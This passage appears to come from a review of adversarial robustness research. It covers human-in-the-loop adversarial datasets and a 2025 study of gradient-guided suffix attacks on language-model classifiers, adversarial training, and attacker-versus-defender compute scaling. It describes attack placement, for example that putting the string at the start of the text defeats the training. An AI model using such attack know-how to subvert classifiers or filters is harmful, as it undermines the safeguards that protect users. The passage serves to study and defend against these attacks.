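Other projects have run similar loops between writers and models, mostly on tasks where people can easily fool the model. Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues released in 2019, is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Writers saw a passage and a target answer and tried to write a statement that the model would get wrong. Other people checked the statements that fooled the model. The researchers ran three rounds, each with a stronger model. Training on the collected examples also improved results on several existing tests of the same task.

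Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, turned this procedure into an ongoing public benchmark for several language tasks. Its main purpose is to keep tests difficult as models improve, but the errors people find can also be used as training data.

Training on examples that people write to fool a model doesn't always help on other inputs. In a 2021 experiment on question answering, Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned some writers to compose questions that would fool a model and others to compose questions in the normal way, then trained models on each set. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on varied questions from other sources. Because the assignment was random, this is unusually good evidence that the collection method caused the difference. A likely explanation is that writers concentrate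 on whatever fools the current model, so their questions don't represent what people normally ask.

More rounds may correct some of this distortion, because a trick stops working once the model has learned it. Wallace and colleagues tested this in 2021 over 20 rounds on a natural language inference task. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on normally collected examples. That supports Ziegler's argument for frequent updates. But the writers worked from a small set of passages, and 20 rounds could cover those far more thoroughly than the language a deployed classifier has to handle.

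### Larger language models

Human attackers are too slow for the thousands of searches needed to compare many models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) automated the search by restricting the attack to a short string of extra text, which doesn't change what the rest of the input says. Their main attack used gradients to choose the string separately for each input. They adapted language models from two families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and deciding whether a film review is positive. They measured how often the attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

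Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against the attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a simple task of identifying the longer of two words, size made no difference.

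Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training helped models of every size they tested. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

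Five rounds add only 1,000 adversarial examples to the pool, far fewer than image networks need. The restricted attack probably explains much of why so few were enough. Every adversarial text had its extra string in the same place, so a classifier could learn to ignore that part of the input.

Tests with other attacks fit this explanation. Training against the gradient-guided attack also protected models against a weaker attack that appended its string in the same place. When the researchers moved the string to a point 90% of the way through the text, the large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model. They ran this last test only once because of its cost, but models of every size failed similarly. Like the Android detectors, the models were least robust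 when the attacker did something that the training examples had not included.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. For any one model, the relationship was roughly

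$$\text{attack computation} \propto (\text{defence computation})^{k}, \qquad k < 1 .$$

If $k$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who increased computation for adversarial training 100-fold would force the attacker to increase theirs only tenfold. For every model size in the study, the attacker could keep up by increasing computation more slowly than the defender did.

However, larger models started with an advantage. When defences used the same amount of computation, attacking a larger model took more. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. This forecast is less certain than the trend itself because it extends beyond the models they trained and, like the image scaling laws, assumes that attack and defence methods stay the same.

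The comparison also leaves out how often each side needs compute. A defender does adversarial training once, while an attacker needs compute for each altered text, which favours the defender when attackers need many successes. But the defender also has to run the larger model on every ordinary input. And an attacker who can move the extra string to the beginning of the text can succeed without using more compute than the defender.
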